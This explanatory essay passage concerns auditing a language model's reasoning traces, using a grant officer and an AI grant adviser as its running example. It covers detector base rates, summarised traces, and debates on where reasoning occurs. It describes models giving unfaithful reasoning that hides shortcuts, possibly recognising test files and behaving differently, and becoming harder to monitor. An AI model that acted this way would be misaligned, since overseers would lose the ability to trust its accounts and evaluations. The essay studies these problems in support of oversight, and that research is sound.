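Suppose a detector catches 80% of traces written for a predetermined conclusion and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 grant traces have this fault, the detector flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

sp / [sp + e(1 − p)],

where p is the share of traces with the fault, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and e is the share of sound traces that it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

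| Traces with the fault | Correct flags per 1,000 traces | False flags per 1,000 traces | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 208 | 74 | 74% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The top row matches the share of unfaithful traces in the set that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 340 of 1,303. Researchers often include many faulty traces in a test set because they need examples to study. If an officer assumed that flags were equally reliable in her own work, most of her accusations against the adviser could be unfair.

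A detector can have high overall accuracy and still be poor at identifying unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues tested a detector that cuts reasoning short to see whether the answer changes. On one model's solutions to algebra problems, it agreed with experts 89% of the time, but its kappa was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Apparently few of those traces were unfaithful, so a detector could get a high score by flagging almost nothing.

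If 5% of traces have the fault, the officer's detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%, down from 10%, for four out of five flags to be right. Alternatively, she could apply a second test with the same error rates to the 135 flagged traces. If the two tests made independent mistakes, the second would also flag about 32 affected traces and 9 or 10 sound ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. But two readers of the same persuasive trace might well make the same mistake, so a better second test would be to swap the charities' names and run the model again.

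A flag can still be useful if it only leads to another test. The officer might reasonably retest 135 files to find 40 serious problems, but she shouldn't report all 135 as biased decisions.

### Summaries and recognised tests

Sometimes the officer can't read the reasoning itself. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how the APIs for Claude and OpenAI models can return a short summary instead of the full trace. A summary could leave out hedges, changes of direction and corrections, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, so counting second thoughts in it would partly measure how it was written. The officer also can't use a summary for the cutting tests, but she can still change the file and compare recommendations.

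Those comparisons assume that the adviser treats her test files like ordinary applications. A model might behave differently if it recognised a test, perhaps because an invented charity had an unusually perfect file. Even her measurement of the accounts' effect could then be wrong. She can reduce the risk by lightly editing real applications instead of inventing them. She can also submit unedited applications from the archive and check whether the funding rate matches the adviser's usual rate on similar files. A large gap would be a warning, but a match wouldn't prove that the adviser treated the edited files normally.

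Newer models may not be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's looped design would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning steps people can't read at all.

### Whether the trace is where reasoning happens

How much such designs would hide depends on how much reasoning takes place in the text now. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three views:

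- Reasoning happens mainly in the written text. The best evidence comes from systems that force the answer to depend on written steps, for example by passing them to a separate program that calculates the result.
- Writing helps mainly because it gives the model more computation. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces their reasoning.
- Reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states. Researchers can sometimes predict from these states whether an answer will be right before the relevant reasoning appears, and can improve answers by changing the states directly.

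Wang favours internal states as the default explanation but accepts that the right explanation varies with the task. That qualification matters because the rows of dots that Lanham and colleagues tried did not help their model. Many other experiments changed the text, the internal states and the amount of computation together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Wang's view would lose support if editing the text repeatedly affected answers more than changing the internal states did in experiments that held computation constant.

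Some researchers would rather make the reasoning trace matter more to the model's answer than debate how much it matters now. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) presents unrepresentative traces as a problem for research to fix, not a reason to stop using traces as evidence. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) train models so that information from the prompt reaches the answer through the trace instead of bypassing it. They report that this made shortcuts easier to see in the trace.

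If this worked for the grant adviser, the officer could learn more by cutting and editing its traces, but she still couldn't assume that they described its reasoning accurately. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) made answers depend more on the written reasons, but according to the paper, this doesn't show that the reasons reflect the model's internal process. The method could also make the effect of a wrong reason worse.

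Psychologists had a similar difficulty with people who thought aloud while solving problems. According to *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), they classified each remark as a mental operation and checked it against an independent record of what the person had done. To check the adviser's account of its reasoning this way, the officer would need a record that the adviser had not written. Her most direct source would be the adviser's activations.
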